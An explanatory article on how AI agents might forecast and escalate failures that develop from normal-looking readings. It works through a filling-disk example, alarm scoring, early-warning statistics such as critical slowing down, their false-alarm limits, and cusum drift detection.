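# Training AI agents to escalate normal-looking situations that are heading for trouble

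## What it means for a normal-looking situation to be heading for trouble

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps. For example, it might run a command, read the output and then pick the next command. An agent escalates when it hands a decision or a warning to a person, or to a more capable system, before acting further. Most work on escalation deals with agents that have met something strange or do not know what to do. Escalation is harder when nothing looks strange and the agent knows what to do next, but events are heading toward failure. Research on training agents to escalate in that case is new, and it borrows from older work on monitoring machines, patients and the weather.

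Suppose an agent looks after a database whose disk is 62% full. Over the past year the disk has been between 40% and 75% full, so this reading is in-distribution, meaning that it resembles the situations the agent met in training or usually meets at work. But the disk is now filling by 0.8 percentage points a day. At that rate it will be 95% full in about 41 days, and the database will no longer be able to write. New storage takes 30 days to arrive, so the agent has about 11 days to give a useful warning. The disk will then be about 71% full, which is still within its usual range, so an agent that escalates only unusual readings would escalate too late.

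Lead time is the time between a warning and the failure it warns of. A warning today would have a lead time of 41 days. If new storage is the only remedy, a lead time under 30 days is useless here. The horizon, H, is the period ahead that a forecast of failure covers, and it must be longer than the remedy takes. An agent with a seven-day horizon would correctly report for the next 34 days that no failure was due within seven days.

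Dória and Campos (2026) build this requirement into the prediction target in *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability*. At time t, their predictor estimates the chance of a failure between t + Δₗ and t + Δₗ + Δₚ, where Δₗ is the lead time and Δₚ is the length of the prediction window. They set both values to five seconds, using records of Linux machines with deliberately injected faults. The warning time they could get ranged from 38 to 215 seconds, depending on the kind of failure. For the disk, Δₗ would be 30 days.

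The quantity the agent has to estimate is

$$P(\text{failure between } t \text{ and } t+H \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_t$ stand for everything it has observed so far: old disk readings, but also its own actions, job logs and whatever people have told it. The latest reading, $x_t$, is a poor substitute. The disk has stood at 62% before in the past year and writes did not fail afterwards, so an agent going by the level alone has a year of evidence that 62% is safe. The slope changes that answer, and the rest of the history may change it again. Suppose a monthly purge of old logs ended each earlier rise. If the purge still runs, the disk will probably turn round at 70% or so. If somebody switched it off in the spring, 41 days is about right.

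### Unusual states and ordinary states on a bad course

Researchers have developed many methods for detecting unusual inputs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) groups together five branches of this work, including anomaly detection and novelty detection. According to the follow-up survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), all five define some in-distribution and then try to detect whatever falls outside it. Proposals for supervising agents often start from the same idea. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated monitors that track an agent's behaviour, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or escalate to a person.

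If such a detector monitors the disk and treats the past year's readings as in-distribution, it gives no warning until the reading passes 75%, on day 16. The failure is then 25 days away, but new storage takes 30 days. The warning comes five days too late, even though the detector correctly flagged the first out-of-distribution reading.

Fixed thresholds do no better. Robust Perception's *reduce noise from disk space alerts*, a guide for system operators, explains that the usual alerts at 80% or 90% go off weeks or months early when disk use grows very gradually, and too late when it grows fast. In the running example, an 80% alert goes off about 19 days before the disk is full, and a 90% alert about six days before.

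The obvious fix is to alert on the trend. Prometheus, a widely used monitoring system, has a function for this. *Exploring the predict_linear function* (Onikute, 2026) explains that it fits a straight line to recent readings and extends the line to a chosen future time. Robust Perception's sample rule looks four hours ahead and Onikute's looks 24 hours ahead. Grafana's *alerting on forecasts* uses two weeks of history to look seven days ahead, and alerts if the forecast exceeds 85%. Copied unchanged, all these rules would alert after the last useful moment for the database, the Grafana rule by about ten days. A longer horizon would solve this, but it would mean trusting the line for longer. Onikute warns that sawtooth patterns, which a monthly purge produces in disk usage, make the forecast far too pessimistic or far too optimistic.

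A detector of unusual inputs can catch some normal-looking situations that are heading for trouble if it examines stretches of history instead of single readings. Statisticians distinguish a point anomaly, which is a single odd value, from a collective anomaly, which is a run of values that is odd as a whole although each value is normal. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) gives the example of a bank customer who used to withdraw $500 only occasionally and then does so every day for a week, and notes that some methods for point anomalies miss collective ones altogether. Most methods nonetheless focus mainly on point anomalies, according to *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022).

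But an unusual history is not necessarily dangerous. The bank customer may be paying a builder. Disk usage may have climbed at 0.8 points a day twice last year. The present climb would then not be unusual even as a sequence, and the danger would depend on whether what stopped the earlier climbs will also stop this one.

The history helps prediction more in some cases than in others. For robots, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) found that a monitor using only the current moment predicted failure poorly, and that longer windows improved accuracy but mostly slowed detection. Hospital findings are mixed. *Association of Continuously Measured Vital Signs With Respiratory Insufficiency* cites earlier work by Churpek and colleagues in which the slope, mean and spread of heart rate and breathing rate predicted deterioration better than the current value did. Among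 its own continuously monitored COVID-19 patients, the mean again predicted better than the current value, but slope and spread were less informative, possibly because continuous readings change with every bit of activity. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* suggests that trends in the usual vital signs may not be enough, and that mental state or the effort of breathing may reveal deterioration sooner. If so, detecting trouble depends on which signs are monitored as well as for how long.

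### Drift, debt and precursor events

The filling disk is an example of drift, a slow, continuing change in which each step is small. A rise of 0.8 points is unremarkable on any one day. Drift is recognizable because its steps keep going in the same direction, so they add up instead of canceling out as ordinary fluctuations would.

An agent's own behaviour can drift too. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a two-part monitor called Sentinel. The first part detects erratic behaviour, in which successive plans contradict each other, but it cannot detect a robot that stalls or wanders slowly off course while its output stays consistent. To catch those failures, the second part uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the task is progressing.

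Debt is deferred work that builds up unseen. Unlike drift, which moves the reading itself, debt can leave the usual readings flat. SQLServerCentral describes a case in PostgreSQL, a common database program. Every write uses up a number from a finite counter, and the database can reuse old numbers only after a maintenance process has "frozen" the old rows. If freezing falls behind, the counter approaches a hard limit. The database can still run normally for months or even years, with healthy processor use. In the case described, it eventually stopped accepting writes altogether, and neither a traffic spike nor a recent configuration change had triggered the outage. The maintenance is automatic and mostly goes unnoticed, as Sentry, a software company, writes in its account of the problem. A forecaster could not have predicted the outage from even a perfect record of processor load, because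 it needed data on the counter. Shortcuts in code that make later changes harder are the same sort of debt.

A precursor is an event or pattern that makes a later failure more likely without being a failure itself. Drift and debt can be precursors in this broad sense, but many precursors are single events. For example, the purge job might time out one night and succeed on the second try. The disk reading is the same as if the job had worked the first time, and its final status is "success", but a purge job that has started to time out is more likely to stop working than one that hasn't.

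The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) collected experience with such events from aviation, nuclear power, medicine and other industries. Near misses preceded the Concorde crash, the Paddington rail crash in London and the explosion at the Morton Salt chemical plant. Precursors are much more common than accidents, so they are useful for learning where accidents are too rare to provide much data, but most of them don't lead to an accident. The academy's committee saw no ideal threshold for reporting them, because people leave out significant events, especially ones nobody anticipated, when the threshold is high, and false alarms can swamp the system when it is low. The committee also warned that after an accident people tend to believe anyone watching should have seen it coming, and so they underrate how hard it was to pick out the signal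 beforehand.

### Right alarms, false alarms and silence

Whenever an agent could escalate, one of four things happens.

| | Failure would have followed | No failure would have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent escalates in time | Right alarm | False alarm |
| Agent stays silent, or escalates too late | Missed escalation | Rightly silent |

Weather forecasters have used the same table for over a century, and its most famous instance shows why a single accuracy figure misleads. In March 1884, Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page by Australian weather researchers, lists 28 right alarms, 72 false alarms, 23 missed tornadoes and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2%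 of the time.

Never raising an alarm would have been more accurate than Finley's forecasts because the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs, was only 51 in 2,803, or 1.8%. Recall and precision describe his skill better. Recall is the share of cases that should be caught that the forecaster catches, here 28 of 51, or 55%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 28 of 100. An agent can usually raise its recall by alerting more readily, but this lowers its precision. Whether alarms with 28% precision are worth checking depends on how much harm a miss would do.

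An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When it puts the chance of failure at 30%, failure should follow about 30 times in 100. Finley gave only a yes or a no, but on his record a calibrated "yes" would have been 28% and a calibrated "no" just under 1%. Calibration alone is not enough. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a forecaster who always quotes the base rate is perfectly calibrated but tells nobody which cases to worry about.

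An agent's warning can prevent the failure it predicts, whereas Finley's forecasts could not stop a tornado. Suppose the database agent warns, somebody orders storage, and the disk never reaches 95%. The log then contains an alarm with no failure after it, which looks exactly like a false alarm. That is why the table uses the words "would have followed". Silence is also hard to score, because it usually leaves no record. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) recommends logging the messages an agent considered and withheld along with the ones it showed.

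### Being unsure now and forecasting trouble

Most published work on escalation by agents covers cases where the agent is unsure about what it is doing now and asks. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) define escalation as a decision in which a model makes a prediction, such as whether a hotel guest will cancel, estimates its chance of being right, and escalates if that chance is too low. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that a task requires and measures whether agents notice and ask. Models that solved 75–89% of tasks with complete information, given three attempts, solved only 4–24% when they had to judge for themselves when to ask. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) reviews earlier work that uses uncertainty as a signal for many other actions, from looking up a fact to passing the task to a stronger model.

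None of this would help the database agent, which has nothing to be unsure about. The 62% it reads is correct, and its next routine command is the right one. An agent can also be very unsure even when no trouble is coming, such as when it doesn't know which of two harmless file names a user prefers.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's confidence midway through a long research task is a poor predictor of whether it will fail. Five open-weight models stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The study scored these ratings by AUROC, roughly the chance that a randomly chosen failed run looks riskier than a randomly chosen successful one; 0.5 is guessing. Confidence at the last step scored 0.85, but halfway through, neither confidence nor any of four token-probability measures beat 0.60. Li and colleagues' explanation is that agents often drop one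 line of search and start another, so early doubt concerns a direction the agent later abandons. A filling disk doesn't change direction like this, so the result counts against using an agent's own confidence as an early sign of trouble but leaves open how well signs in its surroundings would work.

Multiplying the agent's confidence at each step also doesn't reliably give the chance that the whole task succeeds. In an example from Lin and colleagues, one coin toss decides both steps of a task. Confidence of ½ at each step is perfectly calibrated, and the product is ¼. But the true chance of success is ½ if both steps need heads, and zero if the first needs heads and the second needs tails. The correct calculation uses the chance that each step fails given everything that happened before it. If that chance is 1% at every step, a 50-step run fails about 40% of the time, even though each step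 looked 99% safe.

In computer operations, agents mostly start work after an alarm. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an incident surfaces, generally through the existing alerting system, and an agent then tries to diagnose and repair it. In that arrangement, the database agent would start on the day a threshold fired, or on day 41.

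A smaller body of work makes forecasts from an agent's trajectory, the full record of its steps and observations in one task, while only the first part, the prefix, exists. *PrefixGuard* (2026) compares ordinary records of agent runs to an aircraft's black box and aims to train the equivalent of a cockpit alarm from them. In *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an auditor sees the prefix at each step and must either let the run continue or raise an alarm at the earliest decisive error. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) similarly defines the point where a run turns bad as the first critical error that the agent fails to correct. The last two monitors are therefore meant to raise an alarm once something has already gone wrong and only the consequences lie ahead. In the database example, nobody has made an error yet, and for the next 11 days the only basis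 for a warning is the trend in the readings.

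## Statistical signs that a stable system is losing its ability to recover

The disk in the running example keeps filling because nothing brings it back to its usual level. Many other systems do return to their usual level after a disturbance. Suppose an autoscaler, a program that adds and removes servers, keeps the load on a group of web servers near 50%. When a burst of traffic raises the load, the autoscaler adds servers, and the load recovers in about a minute. If the autoscaler slowly gets worse at this, the load may still average 50% and stay within its usual range, but it will take longer to recover after each burst.

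Researchers call this increase in recovery time "critical slowing down." It can precede a tipping point, a threshold at which a system suddenly moves to a different state. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) traces the idea to the physics of magnets. Ecologists later turned it into a set of warning signs for lakes, fisheries and other ecosystems. These signs can be detected from a record of ordinary readings, without a detailed model of the system, so they look well suited to an agent whose readings are all normal.

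### How a weaker pull shows up in the readings

Let y be the difference between the current load and its usual level. When y is small, the pull back is roughly proportional to it, and random disturbances keep knocking the load about:

$$dy = -\alpha y\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

Here α is the restoring rate, σ is the strength of the disturbances, and dW is a random increment with mean zero and variance dt. Without the disturbances, y would shrink as $e^{-\alpha t}$, falling to about 37% of its initial size after a time 1/α.

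The variance V of the readings depends on a balance. In a short time dt, the pull multiplies y by (1 − α dt), which lowers the variance by about 2αV dt. The kicks raise it by σ² dt. The two cancel when 2αV = σ², which gives

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\alpha}$$

Now suppose the agent takes a reading at regular intervals of length Δ. Each value of y equals the previous one times $e^{-\alpha\Delta}$, plus fresh noise. The correlation between one reading and the next, called the lag-one autocorrelation, is therefore

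$$\phi = e^{-\alpha\Delta}$$

With one reading a minute and σ = 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Restoring rate α (per minute) | Recovery time 1/α (minutes) | Autocorrelation φ | Variance V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.61 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.82 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 5.0 |

As α falls from 1.0 to 0.1, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance rises tenfold. The average load doesn't appear in either formula and can stay the same.

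How early this happens depends on the kind of tipping point. The usual example is a fold bifurcation, in which the stable state merges with an unstable one and both disappear, so the system has to go somewhere else. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) explains that near a fold, α is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold. As a result, the warning comes late. Suppose conditions worsen steadily, the square-root rule holds all the way, and the system tips on day 100. The variance doubles only by day 75 and doesn't reach ten times its starting value until day 99. An agent whose remedy takes 30 days has to act by day 70, when the variance is 1.8 times its starting value. A Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state gives way to oscillation, gives more notice because α is proportional to the distance itself. With the same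 steady worsening, the variance doubles by day 50 and has more than tripled by day 70.

### From a record of readings to a warning

Nobody observes α directly, so analysts estimate its effects. They remove any slow trend from the record, compute the variance and autocorrelation of the remainder in a sliding window, and check whether both tend to rise.

Leaving out the first step, removing the trend, causes predictable false alarms. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (2019), Jäger and Füllsack simulated twelve smooth forms of growth and decay, each with two kinds of noise. None of these systems could tip, but in eleven cases both the standard deviation and the autocorrelation rose. Where the noise was constant, the affected cases were exactly the curves that get steeper with time, because a steep stretch spreads out the values within a window and makes neighbouring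 values move together. A disk that filled faster every week would produce the same signs, although it has no ability to recover in the first place. Rescaling the data did not help, but every method of removing the trend eliminated all eleven false signals. In the record of global surface temperature, both signs also appeared in the raw data and vanished after detrending. Jäger and Füllsack leave open whether detrending might sometimes remove a genuine signal too.

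A short window gives noisy estimates, while a long one leaves too few separate estimates to show a trend. Du Plessis and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with different detrending methods.

Most studies measure the rise with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of values in the series. It is the number of pairs in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions* (Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong, 2018) gives the series 2, 4, 3, 8 as an example. Five of its six pairs rise and one falls, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A series that always rises has a τ of 1.

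It is hard to know what value of τ should count as a warning. The standard significance test assumes independent values, but neighbouring windows share most of their data. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, point out that any large enough data set will pass this test whether or not a transition is coming. In one of their simulations of a stable system, autocorrelation rose by chance with a τ of 0.7. A better test generates many artificial series with the same short-term correlations but no change in stability, and counts how often they produce a τ as high as the observed one. The result depends on how one builds these series, which researchers disagree about.

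Even a τ that is truly unusual may have nothing to do with recovery. In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) simulated a system that had no tipping point but whose noise grew stronger. The variance had an average τ of 0.87, higher than in any of the seven simulated set-ups that were approaching a tipping point (0.68 to 0.84). Masuda therefore looks at the shape of the rise. Near a tipping point, the variance should rise along a curve that goes to infinity at the threshold, so the method raises an alarm only if such a curve fits much better than a straight line three times in a row. It raised no false alarms in 100 runs with growing noise or in 100 runs of a second system that couldn't tip, and it detected 93–100% of the simulated approaches to a tipping point. It was much less reliable at estimating where the threshold lay, with 21% to 91% of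 estimates, depending on the set-up, falling within a tolerance of one tenth of the range from the starting point to the threshold. Masuda did not try the method on real data, noting that there is still little experimental evidence that variance rises in this way.

### What has to be true for the signs to appear

Du Plessis and colleagues list four assumptions behind the method, and note that studies don't always state them.

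The first assumption behind these signs is that the system tips because a stable state slowly loses its stability. Noise can also tip a system whose restoring rate has not changed, if enough random disturbances happen to push it the same way, and so can fast forcing. For example, an autoscaler that works correctly will still fail if traffic grows faster than new servers can start, and earlier fluctuations in load can't be used to predict this. To forecast this kind of failure, an agent needs to know what is about to affect the system, such as a big sale that opens at noon.

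According to Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, critical slowing down also occurs before gradual, harmless transitions. They also describe theoretical work on systems that recover faster as they approach a transition, so their variance and autocorrelation fall. An agent therefore can't assume a system is safe because its indicators are steady or falling.

The method also assumes that the noise is weak and has a simple structure. If traffic becomes more erratic, σ rises and so does the variance of the load, even though the autoscaler works as well as before. Checking the autocorrelation helps here, because σ does not appear in its formula. But if bursts of traffic start to last longer, successive disturbances resemble each other, and the autocorrelation rises without any change in α.

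The data must also be good enough and frequent enough. Wen and colleagues studied this with exchange rates, where booms and crashes are common and records exist for every transaction. They thinned the data to intervals between 15 seconds and six hours, and found the signs reliably only when the interval was shorter than the time scale of the transitions. They concluded that, with suitable settings, the signs carried information about large movements to come. The formula for φ shows why the interval matters. If the web servers recover in ten minutes instead of one, an agent that reads the load every minute will find an autocorrelation of 0.90, but one that reads it every hour will find about 0.002, because each disturbance dies out long before the next reading.

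Finally, the system must be close enough to the threshold for the simple equations to hold, and conditions must worsen slowly and in a consistent direction. The second wave of COVID-19 in Europe broke this assumption. An epidemic reaches its threshold when R, the average number of people each infected person infects, equals 1, and in theory the indicators should rise as R climbs towards 1. Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, computed ten indicators in 27 countries for the period when R climbed from its low after the first wave to its next peak. No more than three of the ten rose significantly in any country, and in Germany one rose and six fell.

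This happened because R took a median of only 42 days to go from its lowest to its highest value, while cases were still falling from the first wave. That decline masked the small fluctuations the method relies on. In simulations where R stayed low for 200 days before climbing, most indicators distinguished epidemics with a second wave from those without one. When R stayed low for only 25 days and then climbed quickly, the standard test detected almost none of the second waves. Health officials could not have used the falling indicators as an alarm either, because the indicators also fell in simulations without a second wave. An agent that starts measuring recovery right after an incident could have the same problem, because the lingering effects of that incident could hide signs of a new one.

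Even if all four assumptions hold, a rising trend doesn't show when the system will tip. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that a forecast without a horizon can't be tested. One approach they describe estimates α², which falls in a straight line near a fold if conditions worsen steadily, and extends the line to the end of a chosen horizon. If the line drops below a set value, the method forecasts that the system will tip. This resembles the disk forecast, except that the line tracks the strength of recovery instead of the level. The forecast fails if conditions stop worsening or start to improve, or if another part of the system becomes the weakest.

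### How often the signs are wrong

Studies of early warnings have often used systems already known to have tipped, so they provide little information about false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings measured both false alarms and missed transitions on three records: a simulated population heading for collapse, water fleas that experimenters drove towards extinction in a laboratory tank, and an ice-core record of the start of a glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold. They then ran each model 500 times and checked how well an indicator distinguished the two sets of runs.

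The table compares the trend in variance with a likelihood method, which measures how much more probable the data are under one of the two models than the other. The false alarm rate is the share of stable runs that an indicator flags.

| Record | Readings | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | False alarms at 90% detection: likelihood | Detection at 5% false alarms: variance | Detection at 5% false alarms: likelihood |
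|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 49% | 55% | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 81% | 35% | 5% | 34% |
| Glaciation | 121 | 93% | 0% | 5.4% | 100% |

On the glaciation record, the variance was no better than chance, because flagging 90% of runs at random would also catch 90% of the approaching transitions with a 90% false alarm rate. Its best result, a 49% false alarm rate at the same level of detection, would still be unusable for most monitoring. If 20 out of 1,000 systems were heading for a tipping point, the agent would catch 18 of them but also flag about 480 of the 980 stable ones, so fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct.

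Boettiger and Hastings call this a best-case scenario because all the runs came from models that satisfy the method's assumptions. The design also favours the likelihood method, which had to choose between the two models that generated the data. Its perfect score on the glaciation record shows what is possible with plenty of data and the right equations, but an agent will rarely be sure its equations are right.

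In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) compare testing the signs only on past disasters to a mistake made in criminal trials. A prosecutor shows that a random innocent person would be very unlikely to match the evidence, and concludes that a suspect who does match is very unlikely to be innocent. But in a city of millions, several innocent people may match. Similarly, a collapse by chance may be very rare in any one system, but someone who searches a long history for collapses will find some that happened by chance.

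One study simulated 1,000 populations under constant conditions, so that none was approaching a tipping point. Over a long run, 266 died out by chance. Just before collapsing, many of these showed rising variance and autocorrelation, more strongly than the simulations in general did. A population usually gets pulled back after a few bad steps, but the ones that died out took many bad steps in quick succession, and a run of steps in one direction shows up as high autocorrelation and high variance.

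Boettiger and Hastings argue that the warnings were wrong even though these populations did collapse, because at the time of the forecast each population still had a strong pull back to its stable level and was unlikely to collapse. A method based on fitting the two models detected no approaching tipping point in any of the 266, though they caution that it isn't immune to the fallacy either.

If a tester checks an agent's warnings only against incident reports from servers that crashed, some warning signs will seem to work because of how the tester selected the cases. The tester also needs records of similar servers over similar periods in which nothing happened.

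Results from nature have been poor even with such comparisons. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined long plankton records from nine lakes. Lakes are a standard example of ecosystems with tipping points, but only four of the eighteen lake-wide plankton records met the criteria for a critical transition, the type of change the theory covers. Lake Mendota did not, although earlier research had reported an abrupt shift there. The researchers then tested the indicators on 44 series that led up to a transition and 242 that didn't. Most indicators did no better than chance, even after the researchers had chosen the data processing that gave the best predictions for the lakes with transitions. Indicators that combined several species did slightly better than those based on one.

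### Classifiers trained on simulated transitions

Real tipping points are too rare to supply much training data, but simulated ones are easy to generate. In 2021 Thomas Bury and co-workers trained a neural network on time series simulated from simple equations, each labelled with the kind of bifurcation it was approaching or with "no transition". Near a bifurcation, very different systems behave like one of a few simple equations, so a network trained on those equations might detect an approaching bifurcation in a system that wasn't in its training data. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to systems that change in separate steps. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (Zhuge, Li and Chen, 2025) describes a network trained to predict where the tipping point lies, including from irregularly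 spaced readings.

Du Plessis and colleagues say such classifiers have higher detection rates, fewer false alarms and potentially longer lead times than variance or autocorrelation. A network can detect patterns in the fluctuations that neither statistic captures. Some classifiers have put the probability of tipping at 100% well in advance. It isn't clear what that figure means, because conditions could still change and the system might never reach the threshold.

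The classifiers are still prone to false alarms on cases unlike their training data. A network learns to distinguish transitions from harmless series using the examples it is trained on, so if all the harmless examples were steady, it may mistake a harmless but fluctuating series for a coming transition. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore consider it crucial to train on a representative set of harmless cases. For an agent, those would include backups, software releases, holiday traffic and everything else that disturbs a healthy system.

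The performance of EWSNet, the classifier in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* (2022), depended heavily on the test data. It classified six of eight climate records correctly, although only one of the models in its training set described the atmosphere. It performed poorly on the lakes studied by O'Brien and colleagues.

A classifier can nevertheless learn to ignore some false signals that simpler statistics mistakenly flag. For *Echoes Before Collapse* (2025), Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch trained a network to detect flickering, in which noise makes a system jump back and forth between two states before it settles in the new one. They tested whether it could distinguish flickering from harmless, temporary increases in noise in six simulated systems absent from its training data. Variance performed close to chance, and the network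 did much better on all six. On real data, the network detected flickering in three records but missed it in two others, both of dormouse body temperature. The researchers suspect that the temperature spikes in those two were spaced differently from anything in the training set.

The most recent approach uses in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples supplied with the question, without retraining. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) presents TipPFN, a model that receives a new record along with up to three earlier episodes from the same system. Each earlier episode includes the system's distance from its tipping point at every moment. TipPFN then estimates that distance for the new record.

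The table shows some of the results as AUROC. A score below 0.5 means that harmless records tended to look riskier than dangerous ones.

| System | Variance trend | 2021 classifier | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of Atlantic Ocean circulation, slow loss of stability | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Model of Atlantic Ocean circulation, fast forcing | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
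| Water fleas, real data | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Epileptic seizures, real data | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Average of 12 systems outside the basic training types | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

In the two Atlantic rows, performance depended heavily on the mechanism. Variance and the 2021 classifier both did very well when the circulation slowly lost stability. When fast forcing tipped it, they ranked the cases mostly backwards, and so did TipPFN without examples. Two examples brought TipPFN back above 0.9. None of the methods worked on the seizure data.

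Part of TipPFN's advantage comes from extra information. In the simulations, it also received variables that respond to the outside forcing, whereas the variance trend and the 2021 classifier used only one series. Its scores fell when the examples it was given came from a different version of the system. Without any examples, TipPFN signalled instability in a power grid two minutes before the failure became apparent, and it estimated the date a laboratory population of bacteria collapsed to within about a week. Because both systems failed, these results don't show how often TipPFN would raise an alarm about a grid that keeps running.

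### What an agent's environment would need

A power grid is about as close to computer operations as this research has come. Wen and colleagues list 32 papers on early warnings from 2014 to 2017, covering ecosystems, climate, finance, housing, disease and one power system, but no software. None of the later tests described above involved software or an AI agent either. Using these signs in an agent's environment is therefore still untested, and the theory suggests it would work in some places and not in others.

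These signs would be useful only in an environment where something pulls the reading back to a usual level and the danger comes from that pull weakening. The load on the web servers may qualify, as may the time a service takes to clear its backlog after a burst of requests. The filling disk, the PostgreSQL counter that runs towards a hard limit and a codebase gathering shortcuts do not qualify, because they have no usual level to return to. The pull would also have to weaken slowly compared with recovery, so that the agent could observe many recoveries before the system tips. The agent would need to take readings at intervals shorter than the recovery time, and it would need a way to tell a weaker pull from stronger disturbances, such as a separate record of incoming traffic.

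Software has some advantages over lakes. Engineers can easily take readings every second. A company may run hundreds of nearly identical servers, and the healthy ones could act as the experimental controls that Boettiger and Hastings found missing from historical records. Engineers could also disturb a test copy on purpose and time its recovery, which measures α without sliding windows.

A simpler method is often available. For epidemics, Dablander and colleagues suggest that estimating R and forecasting when it will pass 1 may be more reliable than looking for critical slowing down. Similarly, an agent that can read how many spare servers the autoscaler has left, or how long each takes to start, should forecast from those figures first.

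## Detecting slow drift by adding up small deviations

Rising variance and autocorrelation can reveal that a system recovers more slowly, but often the average itself changes. Suppose the database agent also runs a nightly backup, which takes 60 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. A disk then develops a small fault, and from that night on the average is 62 minutes, a shift of half a standard deviation. Most backups now take between 58 and 66 minutes, as many did before the fault.

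The traditional check puts a fixed limit on each reading, usually three standard deviations either side of the average. Here the limits are 48 and 72 minutes. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, a healthy backup falls outside them on 0.27% of nights, so there is a false alarm about every 370 nights. After the shift, the upper limit is 2.5 standard deviations above the new average instead of three, and the chance of an alarm rises only to 0.64% a night, which makes the average wait 155 nights. The check is slow because it uses only one night's reading at a time, so months of slightly long backups don't make an alarm any more likely.

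### Keeping a running total

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method that adds the small deviations together. It is known as the cumulative sum, or cusum:

$$S(t) = \max\big(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - \mu - k\big)$$

Here x(t) is tonight's reading, μ is the usual average, and k is an allowance subtracted every time. The agent raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

For the backup, let k be 1 minute (0.25 standard deviations) and h be 32 minutes (8 standard deviations). A 63-minute backup adds 2 minutes to the total, and a 58-minute backup subtracts 3. While the average is 60, the total tends to fall by a minute a night. It can't go below zero, so a run of quick backups can't offset slow ones later. Once the average is 62, the total tends to rise by a minute a night, and it would take 32 nights to climb from zero to the threshold. Random variation shortens this to 29 nights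 in the standard tables.

That figure is for two sums, one for upward shifts and one for downward. Together they give a false alarm about every 368 nights, almost the same rate as the fixed limit, but the warning comes after four weeks instead of five months.

The table shows the average number of readings before an alarm. The top row, with no shift, is the time between false alarms.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Three-sigma limit | Cusum, k = 0.25, h = 8 | Cusum, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
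|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 368 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 29 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

A fixed limit catches very large shifts sooner than a cusum does, so engineers often run both, according to a statistics textbook's *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. The chapter works through 15 simulated readings with a standard deviation of 5, whose average moves from 50 to 56.5 after the seventh. None reaches the upper limit of 65, and the highest comes before the shift. A cusum with k = 0.5 and h = 5 is at 0.14 when the average moves, then climbs to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91. The last value exceeds h and triggers an alarm on the fifth reading after the shift.

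*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports a similar result for real equipment, using records of escalator faults in which the times between faults and the repair times got shorter. An adaptive cusum set to allow only one false alarm in about 3,000 observations raised an alarm by the 16th observation. A check on single readings never raised an alarm, even when set to allow one false alarm in 50.

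The cusum also helps an agent write a useful warning. The last time S was zero is a rough estimate of when the shift began. If N readings have arrived since then, μ + k + S/N estimates the new average. In the textbook example this gives 55.2, a bit below the true 56.5, because N includes some readings from before the shift. An operator learns more from "Backups have taken about two minutes longer since early March" than from "last night's backup took 66 minutes".

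In this branch of statistics, an alarm is false only if nothing has changed, but for an agent, an alarm about a harmless change is false too. For example, if the backup has to finish within 80 minutes and its running time has settled at 62, the agent doesn't need to wake anyone.

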